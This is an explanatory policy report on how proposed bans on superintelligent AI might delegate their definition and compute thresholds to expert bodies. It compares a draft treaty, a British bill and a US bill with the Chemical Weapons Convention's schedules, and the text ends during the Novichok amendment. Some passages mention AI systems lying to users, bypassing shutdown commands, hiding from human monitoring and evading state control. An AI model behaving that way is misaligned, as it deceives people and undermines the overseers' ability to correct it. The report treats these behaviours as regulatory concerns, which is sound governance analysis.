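# Delegating the definition of superintelligence to expert bodies with updatable technical annexes

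## Why a ban might leave its definition to an expert body

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that exceeds human performance across essentially all cognitive tasks. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and some legislators have drafted laws and a treaty that would ban building it. Such a ban must define what it covers, but AI changes so fast that a definition written today may no longer cover the right systems within a few years. Drafters could write the ban in general terms and leave the technical details to an expert body, which could revise them without reopening the whole law. Governments already control toxic chemicals, sensitive exports and dangerous pathogens through lists that are easier to change than the laws behind them.

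### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

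The statement names nobody to judge whether either condition is met. Scientific consensus alone would be hard to establish. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Tarassenko contrasted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, with Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it is much nearer, and placed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between them. Experts who disagree this much about timing may not soon agree on safety, and somebody would have to decide how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows.

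Measuring public support requires deciding who runs the poll and what majority counts. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, reported a US survey in which 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The text leaves open whether a later poll with the opposite result would lift the ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Unlike a public appeal, a criminal statute needs someone to decide whether its conditions have been met.

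### Words that last and numbers that age

The institute has used two wordings. The preamble to the statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's release has "most cognitive tasks". In a statute, the difference could decide a case. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than humans did. A developer charged under the "essentially all" wording could use such gaps as a defence for years, even if its system beat everyone at nearly everything else, but that defence would fail under "most".

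Other texts define superintelligence differently. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US proposal, would include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft, bases its definition on whether a system could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state, rather than on a comparison with humans. When peers asked the British government about regulation, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the definition was still a matter of "ongoing debate" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

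Broad wording has the advantage of still applying when techniques change. A ban on AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work needs no amendment when developers abandon one training method for another. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, lists this neutrality about technique as a benefit of terms such as "superintelligence", but lists as a drawback that there is no agreed way to measure when such a system has arrived. Courts in many countries also read statutory words in their ordinary sense, which may differ from what specialists mean. The review also warns of a habit of treating "real" general intelligence as always about to arrive and hardly ever as already in production.

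A definition based on what a finished system can do also has a weakness that matters more for a ban than for most laws, because people can apply it only after somebody has built the system the ban is meant to prevent. According to the review, one mark of a good regulatory definition is that people can apply it in advance, ideally before development starts.

A numerical limit on training compute is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can repeat the calculation afterwards. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOPS means operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to complete a training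 run of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand such chips, working perfectly, would take eleven or twelve days.

A model's total training compute does not measure how dangerous the model will be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a practical but indirect proxy for risk, and concedes that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a highly capable system. The problem is already visible. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's models that year fell below 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the company had once endorsed as a starting point for regulation (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

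Older laws have had the same problem. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, starting with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to change the figure six times within a decade. A proxy can also fail without becoming outdated. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they forbade states to place them "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without strictly putting them into orbit.

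Supporters of an early, fixed line can cite the 14-day limit on embryo experiments. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the January debate, recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee on human fertilisation proposed it when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The committee settled the moral question before the technology arrived. But the 14-day rule limits the embryo's age, which is what people were worried about, and better laboratory techniques don't change how age is measured. A FLOP limit applies to an input, computation, and better methods change what a given amount of it can produce. The precedent therefore supports drawing a line early much more strongly than it supports never moving it.

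### A fixed ban with a movable list

This arrangement aims to combine durable wording with precise numbers by putting them in separate parts of the law. The statute or treaty contains the general prohibition, in language that its drafters do not expect to change often. A technical annex, sometimes called a schedule, sets the measurable thresholds that determine in practice whether an activity is allowed. An expert body, such as a commission, an agency or a technical secretariat, proposes or decides changes to the annex by a quicker procedure than the one for amending the main text.

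For example, a country could enact the sentence "No person may develop superintelligence" and attach an annex that forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP. As a margin of safety, this limit would be well below the level at which anyone expects superintelligence. Two years later, the expert body might test new models and find that 4 × 10^24 FLOP is now enough to produce the abilities that used to take 10^25. It would propose the lower figure, the minister would sign a regulation, and the new limit would take effect after 90 days' notice, with the sentence in the statute unchanged. A company that had planned a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which was lawful when it ordered the chips, would commit an offence by carrying it out after that date.

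Even with this simple design, the legislature faces a hard choice over whether the general prohibition binds by itself or only through the annex. If it binds by itself, it covers a superintelligence built with less compute than the annex's limit, but developers must then comply with vague wording as well as a number. If it binds only through the annex, developers can rely on the number, but someone could legally build a superintelligence by staying under it.

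The body in the example relied on a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. In its best-known method, METR gives models many tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long those people took. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says such tests are insufficient as the direct trigger for a halt, because some risks are unknown, but that regulators can use them to recalibrate the compute threshold.

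Evaluations require judgement at every step, which is a large part of the case for leaving the definition to specialists. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that capping the computing used in a test can make a model look weaker than it is, because the longest tasks reach the cap first. One of its simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Two honest laboratories using different caps could therefore report different abilities for the same model, so an annex that relied on test scores would have to specify the cap too. The task is not becoming easier either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder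 to measure".

The measure used in a ban may need revision, as well as the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss helps forecast a model's strength, but it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. If a legislature lets its expert body change only the threshold, and not the measure, it may have delegated too little.

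### Advice and decision

Countries usually create such annexes through delegated legislation, which consists of binding rules that a minister, agency or commission makes under a power granted by the legislature. Legislatures keep differing amounts of control over these rules. In the United Kingdom, some need a vote of approval in Parliament (the affirmative procedure), while others stand unless Parliament annuls them (the negative procedure). The European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act through a delegated act, without going through the full legislative process.

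An expert body's power over the definition depends on whether it advises or decides. An advisory body sends a recommendation to someone with political authority, who may adopt, alter or ignore it, while a deciding body can change the law by its own vote. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board of AI experts alongside a new federal agency that enforces the ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge of their draft treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They argue that the agreement will be more responsive if fewer parties are needed to change it. The council's members are states, so it may take expert advice but answers to governments.

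The line between advising and deciding is less sharp in practice than on paper. If a minister may act only on the experts' proposal, the experts can block a change by not proposing it. If the experts must publish their advice, a minister who rejects it has to explain why. Who can start or stop a change is therefore a better basis for comparing regimes than the body's title.

### Four tests

Four tests serve here to judge any such arrangement: adaptability, resistance to capture, legitimacy and legal certainty.

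Adaptability means being able to move the operative threshold as the technology changes. The evidence comes from the amendment records of existing lists for chemicals, exports and pathogens, which show how long a change took once somebody saw the need, and from measurements of AI progress, which show how quickly a regulator must act. The older regimes deal with technologies that have mostly moved more slowly than AI, so any failure to keep up is a serious warning, and their successes may not carry over. Delegation does not guarantee speed. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara complained in the January debate that the codes through which Ofcom, the British communications regulator, polices online safety take too long to develop and often face legal challenge, or the fear of it.

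A regulator or expert body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it regulates, or of the government of the day. A body that sets AI thresholds would be exposed to capture by industry because it would depend on AI companies for facts, and they usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a change that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. An expert body would have to weigh that advice without access to every rival's figures. On capture by government, Baroness Neville-Jones argued in the Lords that findings carry more weight when they come from institutions separate from government. Studies of who sits on expert bodies, who pays them and how they vote can help show whether a body has been captured, as can its voting rules. Such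 studies seldom settle the question, because a threshold that suits the industry may also be the right one.

Legitimacy concerns whether the public, and the people bound by a threshold, have good reason to accept it from officials they did not elect. Relevant evidence includes records of how legislatures review and overturn delegated rules, court rulings on how much a legislature may delegate, and surveys of trust in experts. Surveys can show that people would go along with a decision, but not that the body had a right to make it. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll gave a view on when superintelligence may be developed, not on whom they would trust to set the threshold.

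Legal certainty requires that people can find out beforehand what the law forbids. This matters greatly for the British draft, which carries sentences of up to life imprisonment. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, add a practical standard that reasonable experts should largely agree on how a definition classifies a given activity, even when companies reframe their work to escape it. The most direct evidence comes from court rulings on crimes whose scope depends on a delegated list, because judges have had to decide whether such laws are certain enough, though each ruling binds only its own legal system.

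Certainty and adaptability conflict, as the invented case shows. The 90 days' notice makes the new threshold fair to developers, but a developer with a thousand of the chips described earlier could complete a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. It could therefore start and finish the run that the expert body wanted to prevent before the threshold took effect.

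## What the draft bans of 2025 and 2026 delegate, and to whom

Three of the bans drafted in 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare: a model treaty, a British bill and an American bill. Each lets somebody revise the working limits after adoption, but none gives independent experts the final decision. That decision would belong to the United States and China under the treaty, to a minister and Parliament under the British bill, and to a new federal department under the American bill. No country has applied any of these texts, so it is not known how quickly or fairly anyone would use these powers.

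### A treaty that presumes intent

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Article I of the draft forbids the parties from developing superintelligence by any means, or permitting activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

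No inspector could safely test whether a system fits that definition, so the draft relies on a presumption. If a developer exceeds the limits in Article IV without permission from the agreement's technical body, the parties must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The draft includes the post-training limit because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which anyone can download. Although the agreement could not stop people from using those models, it could stop them from making large modifications.

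Article XII lets states take "protective actions" against anyone whose activities aim at superintelligence, including, as a last resort, cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Because training above the limit is presumed to have that aim, a technical revision of the limit would also change when a state could claim a right to use force.

Developers get no matching protection for staying below the limit. Article I's general prohibition still applies to a superintelligence built with 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold only makes violations easier to prove.

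Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited training compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and because it left a buffer in case algorithms improved. The limit was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They call their figures guesses that need more study. They put the figures in the articles to make the draft more concrete, but expect that a final treaty might move such details to annexes. Article IV already works much like a technical annex, because the technical body can change its thresholds without a formal amendment.

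Closely related texts suggest that numerical limits need revising more often than wording. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* comes from the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause human extinction. Its treaty text has the same definition of superintelligence and the same presumption. But according to a note, one of its limits is twice the figure the book presented as clearly safe.

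### One change of threshold, step by step

The agreement leaves everyday work to a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. Article XIII lets this body test models that developers trained within the limits, partly to find out whether the limits need to change. If its tests showed that 10^23 FLOP now produces abilities that used to take 10^24, the body might want to lower the threshold for banned training to match.

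Under Article III, the body proposes the change through its Director-General. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, oversees the body, and each member can veto its decisions. If the Director-General thinks that waiting would pose a security risk, they can impose the lower limit at once without asking either government. The limit lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block that approval.

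The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Article III lets the body "propose" them, which suggests that they need the Council's agreement to take effect. Articles IV and XIV let it "modify" thresholds and "change" definitions, subject to the veto, which suggests that a new limit stands unless a member objects. On the second reading, a routine change would remain in force if governments did nothing, whereas an emergency change would expire. Article III also has no rule on whether the Director-General may impose the same emergency limit again on the thirty-first day.

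Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP would also require the technical body to shrink the cluster of chips that people may keep outside monitored facilities. The agreement allows up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, at optimistic but realistic efficiency, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, an unmonitored group could reach 10^23 FLOP and break the new ban in 73 days.

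The Director-General could also use the emergency power to lower the limit on cluster size overnight, but enforcing the lower limit would be much harder and might take longer. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They consider even the limit of 16 challenging to enforce.

The draft does address the risk that developers will rush to finish a large run before a lower limit takes effect. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the training code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The technical body can also pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. These rules make long notice periods less dangerous, but they require developers to open their work to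 two rival governments.

### What the technical body cannot change

MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter May 2026 account of the agreement, lets the technical body update "most definitions and implementation methods", subject to a veto. Article XIV refers more narrowly to "specific definitions and implementation methods", such as those relevant to six articles on training, chips, verification and inspections. Changes to the basic purposes of those articles, or to the governance structure, require an amendment.

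Article II, which contains the definition of superintelligence, is not among the six, so the most natural reading is that only the Council can change the definition. But Article II also contains the rule for counting FLOP. The draft converts operations at different levels of numerical precision to a standard 16-bit format or takes the raw total, whichever is higher. That rule is clearly relevant to Article IV, so the technical body could probably change it. This could allow more or less training without changing the figure of 10^24.

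To amend the treaty, the Executive Council need only circulate the proposal to the other parties and then reach consensus. The same two governments control both the main text and the thresholds, whereas most treaties make an annex easier to change by requiring fewer governments to agree. The main advantages of the technical route are that specialists can start a change themselves and, in an emergency, put it into force for a month.

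Every other country would have to accept limits it could not vote on. It could recommend amendments through the Director-General and attend a review conference every three years. It could also withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies, but that gives a country such as India or France little reason to regard the thresholds as its own.

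The experts would also depend on the two governments for their jobs. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, which it can renew once, and can recall the Director-General. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. A Director-General who wanted a second term would therefore have a reason to avoid emergency limits that Washington or Beijing disliked.

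### Lists that forbid by default

Better training methods weaken a compute threshold, so the draft treaty limits training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. A new method is forbidden at that scale until the body approves it, so slow decisions delay developers without weakening the ban. They would also delay methods that make AI safer. The whitelist does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

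Article VIII extends control to research on more efficient AI chips, approaches to AI other than machine learning, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, and improvements that would greatly reduce the compute needed for superintelligence. The technical body's Research Controls division decides which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. It can also change the definitions under the procedure in Article III. Each party sends a representative to the division, so countries without a seat on the Council have more say over the research controls than over the compute limits.

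Researchers would find these rules harder to follow than a numerical limit. Someone testing a new training method may not know whether it will "dramatically reduce" the compute needed until the experiment is over. The division must answer questions about where the boundaries lie, which would help researchers who ask in advance. But they would have to describe a possibly dangerous idea to officials to learn whether they may pursue it.

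Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Congress restricted all data on making atomic weapons and left the new Atomic Energy Commission to decide what people could safely publish. Data stayed restricted unless the Commission released it. The government could describe atomic weapons and fissionable material fairly clearly, but research that advances general-purpose AI is much harder to separate from ordinary computer science.

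### The British bill: lists under a minister

The MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI had drafted a text with that title. Clause 3 of this draft covers AI that can seriously damage British security by neutralising, displacing or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The clause gives the minister no power to change this definition.

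The draft gives the Secretary of State control over three lists of precursors to superintelligence. Precursor resources are measurable inputs essential to building it. Precursor skills are abilities of an AI system that suggest superintelligence is getting close. Precursor accelerants are research goals whose achievement would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible.

Parliament would set a minimum for each list. The minister would have to include computing capacity as a resource, and automated AI research and development as an accelerant. The compulsory skills are cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. In each case the draft addresses systems that can act without meaningful human direction. The minister may add entries that fit the statutory descriptions, but those clauses do not allow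 the minister to remove the compulsory ones.

Under clause 7, an activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so a minister who added a skill to these lists would widen the main criminal offence. The courts would still have some control, because a new skill must be one that people can reasonably regard as a sign of approaching superintelligence.

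Unlike the treaty, the clauses on precursors contain no FLOP limit. The government would monitor computing capacity, partly through customer records kept by designated suppliers. For skills, the test is whether an improvement is "material", which under clause 13 depends on what a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would conclude from the evidence available at the time. Regulations may set thresholds and testing methods, but a court may treat the results only as evidence, not as conclusive proof.

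A developer could therefore stay below every published threshold and still be prosecuted if expert witnesses thought the improvement meaningful, or exceed a threshold and be acquitted. This makes the ban harder to evade by training a model to score just under a threshold. It also moves much of the decision from the annex to the courtroom, where the prosecution and the defence might each find a qualified expert to support them.

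If researchers found that an ability to hide from human monitoring was a better warning sign than any of the four compulsory skills, the Secretary of State could add it by regulation as a fifth skill. Parliament would have to approve the regulation under the affirmative procedure. The Secretary of State would then update the precautions that developers must take. These must cover filtering training data and avoiding training that rewards a precursor skill. They must also address harmless abilities that lead to dangerous ones, as skill at finding software bugs might lead to skill at cyberattack.

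Before issuing the precautions, the minister must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" explaining how AI development could improve a precursor skill, how each precaution would reduce that risk, and why the rules are adequate without going further than necessary. The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. This duty is stronger than a bare power to update a list, because the government must explain itself regularly even when it wants to leave the rules unchanged. But a review that changes nothing satisfies the duty, and nobody outside the government can force it to add an entry to the lists.

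None of the clauses on definitions, offences or precautions gives a role to an expert body. The minister must "have regard to" the best available scientific evidence, and would probably ask the AI Security Institute for it. The draft doesn't require the minister to publish the institute's advice or explain rejecting it. Whether an improvement is material depends on the judgement of a hypothetical expert, much like the "reasonable person" in other areas of law.

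The wording also needs checking before anyone could rely on it, because a company prosecuted over a later addition to the lists would have good reason to look for gaps. Clause 6 requires Parliament's approval for regulations "under subsection (5)", but subsection (5) is the approval requirement itself. ControlAI presumably meant subsection (4), which lets the minister add accelerants. Clause 4 sets no approval procedure for additional resources.

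### The American bill: a department and its advisers

The American sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before its text was released, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar first summarised the bill as covering AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the released bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity, whatever its performance elsewhere.

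The first wording would have banned a system that equalled human professionals in many fields without surpassing them, but the second probably would not. The sponsors made this change in a few weeks while they controlled the text, but a similar change after enactment would need another Act of Congress. This is a good argument for letting somebody update the working limits, but a less convincing one for letting them update the definition itself, since such a small change in wording could make the ban much narrower.

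The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on less capable "advanced" systems. Stan reported that the sponsors' explanatory summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty's limit. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Neither the sponsors' earlier summary nor the press reports describe a procedure for changing the figure.

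The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Somebody would have to decide when the department had met those conditions. The pause would last longer if the department worked slowly, and Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund enough staff. A government that disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and writing lenient rules.

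After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as bypassing a shutdown command.

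The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar said that the bill bans systems with these characteristics. Stan, however, described self-modification as a warning sign. If Casar's account is right, the list could matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models showed a strong tendency to lie to their users. A ban on AI that can deceive people might therefore cover much of the industry unless somebody specified how much deception counts.

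As the sponsors and Roll Call describe it, the bill's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board only advises, and the department makes the rules. Their accounts mention no power for the board to start or block a change. Its influence would depend heavily on whether the department published its advice and how easily the government could replace members who gave unwelcome answers.

The department would have cabinet rank, so the president would nominate its head. In the week of the bill's release, President Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States intended to stay ahead of China. A department head who shared that view could interpret the limits narrowly or grant charters generously, but only Congress could repeal the permanent ban. The ban is therefore better protected from a hostile government than the rules that give it practical effect.

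### One system, three answers

The three definitions would sometimes lead to different decisions about the same AI. A system that outperforms people at most intellectual work but could not threaten a government would be superintelligence under the American bill, but probably not under the treaty or the British draft. A specialised hacking system that could paralyse Britain's police and armed forces might be superintelligence under the British draft, which doesn't require general intelligence. The treaty would cover it only if it could destroy humanity. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the treaty's limit but fall outside the American pause. Under the British draft, its legality would depend mainly on which skills it was likely to improve.

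Both bills call for an international agreement, but these differences would make one harder to operate, because the slowest national procedure could hold up an expert body's quick decision. If Britain and the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's and the Director-General lowered the compute limit for thirty days, each country would have to prohibit training above the new limit within its borders. Unless national law adopted the treaty's thresholds automatically, a British minister might still be waiting for Parliament's approval when the emergency limit expired.

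None of the three texts has become law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and describe it as an example for negotiators to revise. The United States would have to be a founding member, but in September 2026 Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the British and American bills as signs of growing fear that AI will escape human control. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors released it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban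 artificial superintelligence*).

| | Agreement by Scher and colleagues | ControlAI's British draft | Sanders and Casar's US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | AI able to damage national security seriously by defeating or evading the state | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
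| Main text | General ban, definition, presumption of intent | General ban, definition, compulsory precursors | General ban, definition, pause on advanced AI, precursor characteristics |
| Left to later decisions | Compute limits, cluster size, approved techniques, restricted research | Additional precursors, precautions, tests and thresholds | Safety rules, charters, approval of systems |
| Who starts a change | Technical body; the Director-General alone for thirty days | Secretary of State | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
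| Who can stop it | The United States or China | The minister, by not acting; Parliament, for new skills and accelerants | The department, by not acting; Congress, by passing a new law |
| Role of experts | Propose changes and run tests | No body named in the clauses on precursors | Advisory board |
| Status in September 2026 | Proposal by researchers; no state has adopted it | Bill presented; government opposed | Bill introduced; passage unlikely |

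## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general ban with updatable schedules

No government has used the procedures in the AI drafts, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has paired a general ban with changeable lists of chemicals since April 1997. It forbids its 193 member states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The members did not change the lists for more than twenty years. After somebody used an unlisted nerve agent in an English city, the members took over two years to list it.

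### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of chemicals. It covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons, but the exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemical fit the purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

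Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, for example, and chemical companies now need it to make many ordinary products. It counts as a chemical weapon only when someone plans to gas people with it. Quantity can be evidence of purpose. A laboratory could explain having a few grams of nerve agent, perhaps for testing antidotes, but would struggle to explain a tonne.

The treaty also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as a list of chemicals, such as sarin and VX, that have few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with substantial peaceful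 uses, and those in Schedule 3 are widely used in commerce. A member that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must describe the facility to the OPCW, admit inspectors and declare its planned activities every year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt.

Listing a chemical has some legal effects beyond inspection. Police may use riot control agents such as tear gas, but Article II excludes scheduled chemicals from that category. Inspections also cover facilities for unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported 200 industry inspections in 2025, of which 70 were at facilities for scheduled chemicals and 130 at "other chemical production facilities". An AI regime could copy this by letting inspectors visit some data centres below every threshold.

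The Convention's general ban applies whether or not a chemical is on the schedules, so an unlisted nerve agent is illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon. An out-of-date schedule does weaken inspection.

### How members change a schedule

Changing the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard. Under Article XV, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

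Article XV has a simplified procedure for changing the schedules. Any member may send a proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat. The Director-General passes it to all members and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller governing body of member states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes final without a vote.

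A single objection can delay a change but cannot veto it. The proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting at which every member has one vote. The Conference decides it "as a matter of substance", which under Article VIII means by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting.

An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period. Members do not have to ratify it, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed. In practice, the 60-day evaluation period has fallen within the Council's 90-day period, so an uncontested change should take about 360 days, including the 180 days' notice. The Conference could shorten the notice in an emergency,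 but it cannot impose a provisional change immediately, as the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty could.

### Scientists who advise but cannot propose

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gives specialist advice on science and technology, usually when the Director-General asks for it. Article XV gives the board no role in changing the schedules. The board can recommend considering a change, but only a member state can propose one.

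Some governments overlooked this when they needed a change. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that in April 2018 Italy suggested that the Secretariat work with the board and industry on proposals, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. Neither could start the procedure, and six months passed before any member submitted a formal proposal.

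The Director-General's evaluation has more influence than its legal status suggests. It is the only step where the organisation's own specialists must examine the exact text members will vote on, and in 2019 it determined the outcome for one group of chemicals.

### The Novichok amendment

Novichok is an informal name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz recount that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, because they feared that listing the chemicals would expose their intelligence sources and teach others what to make. Vil Mirzayanov, a former chemist in the Soviet programme, later published chemical structures in a book. The advisory board considered the subject in 2011, but according to Kelle it had no information to confirm what Mirzayanov and others had published.

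On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the chemical, and in May the Director-General asked the advisory board to report on new types of nerve agent. On 30 June, before the board had reported, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent in nearby Amesbury. She died in July. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death, according to Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

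The board advised considering whether to change the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. They described each family by a formula with variable parts, which Kelle estimates could cover at least 3 × 10^11 molecules. This made it harder to avoid the list by changing a few atoms. Critics, including Russia, replied that some of those molecules might not be very toxic.

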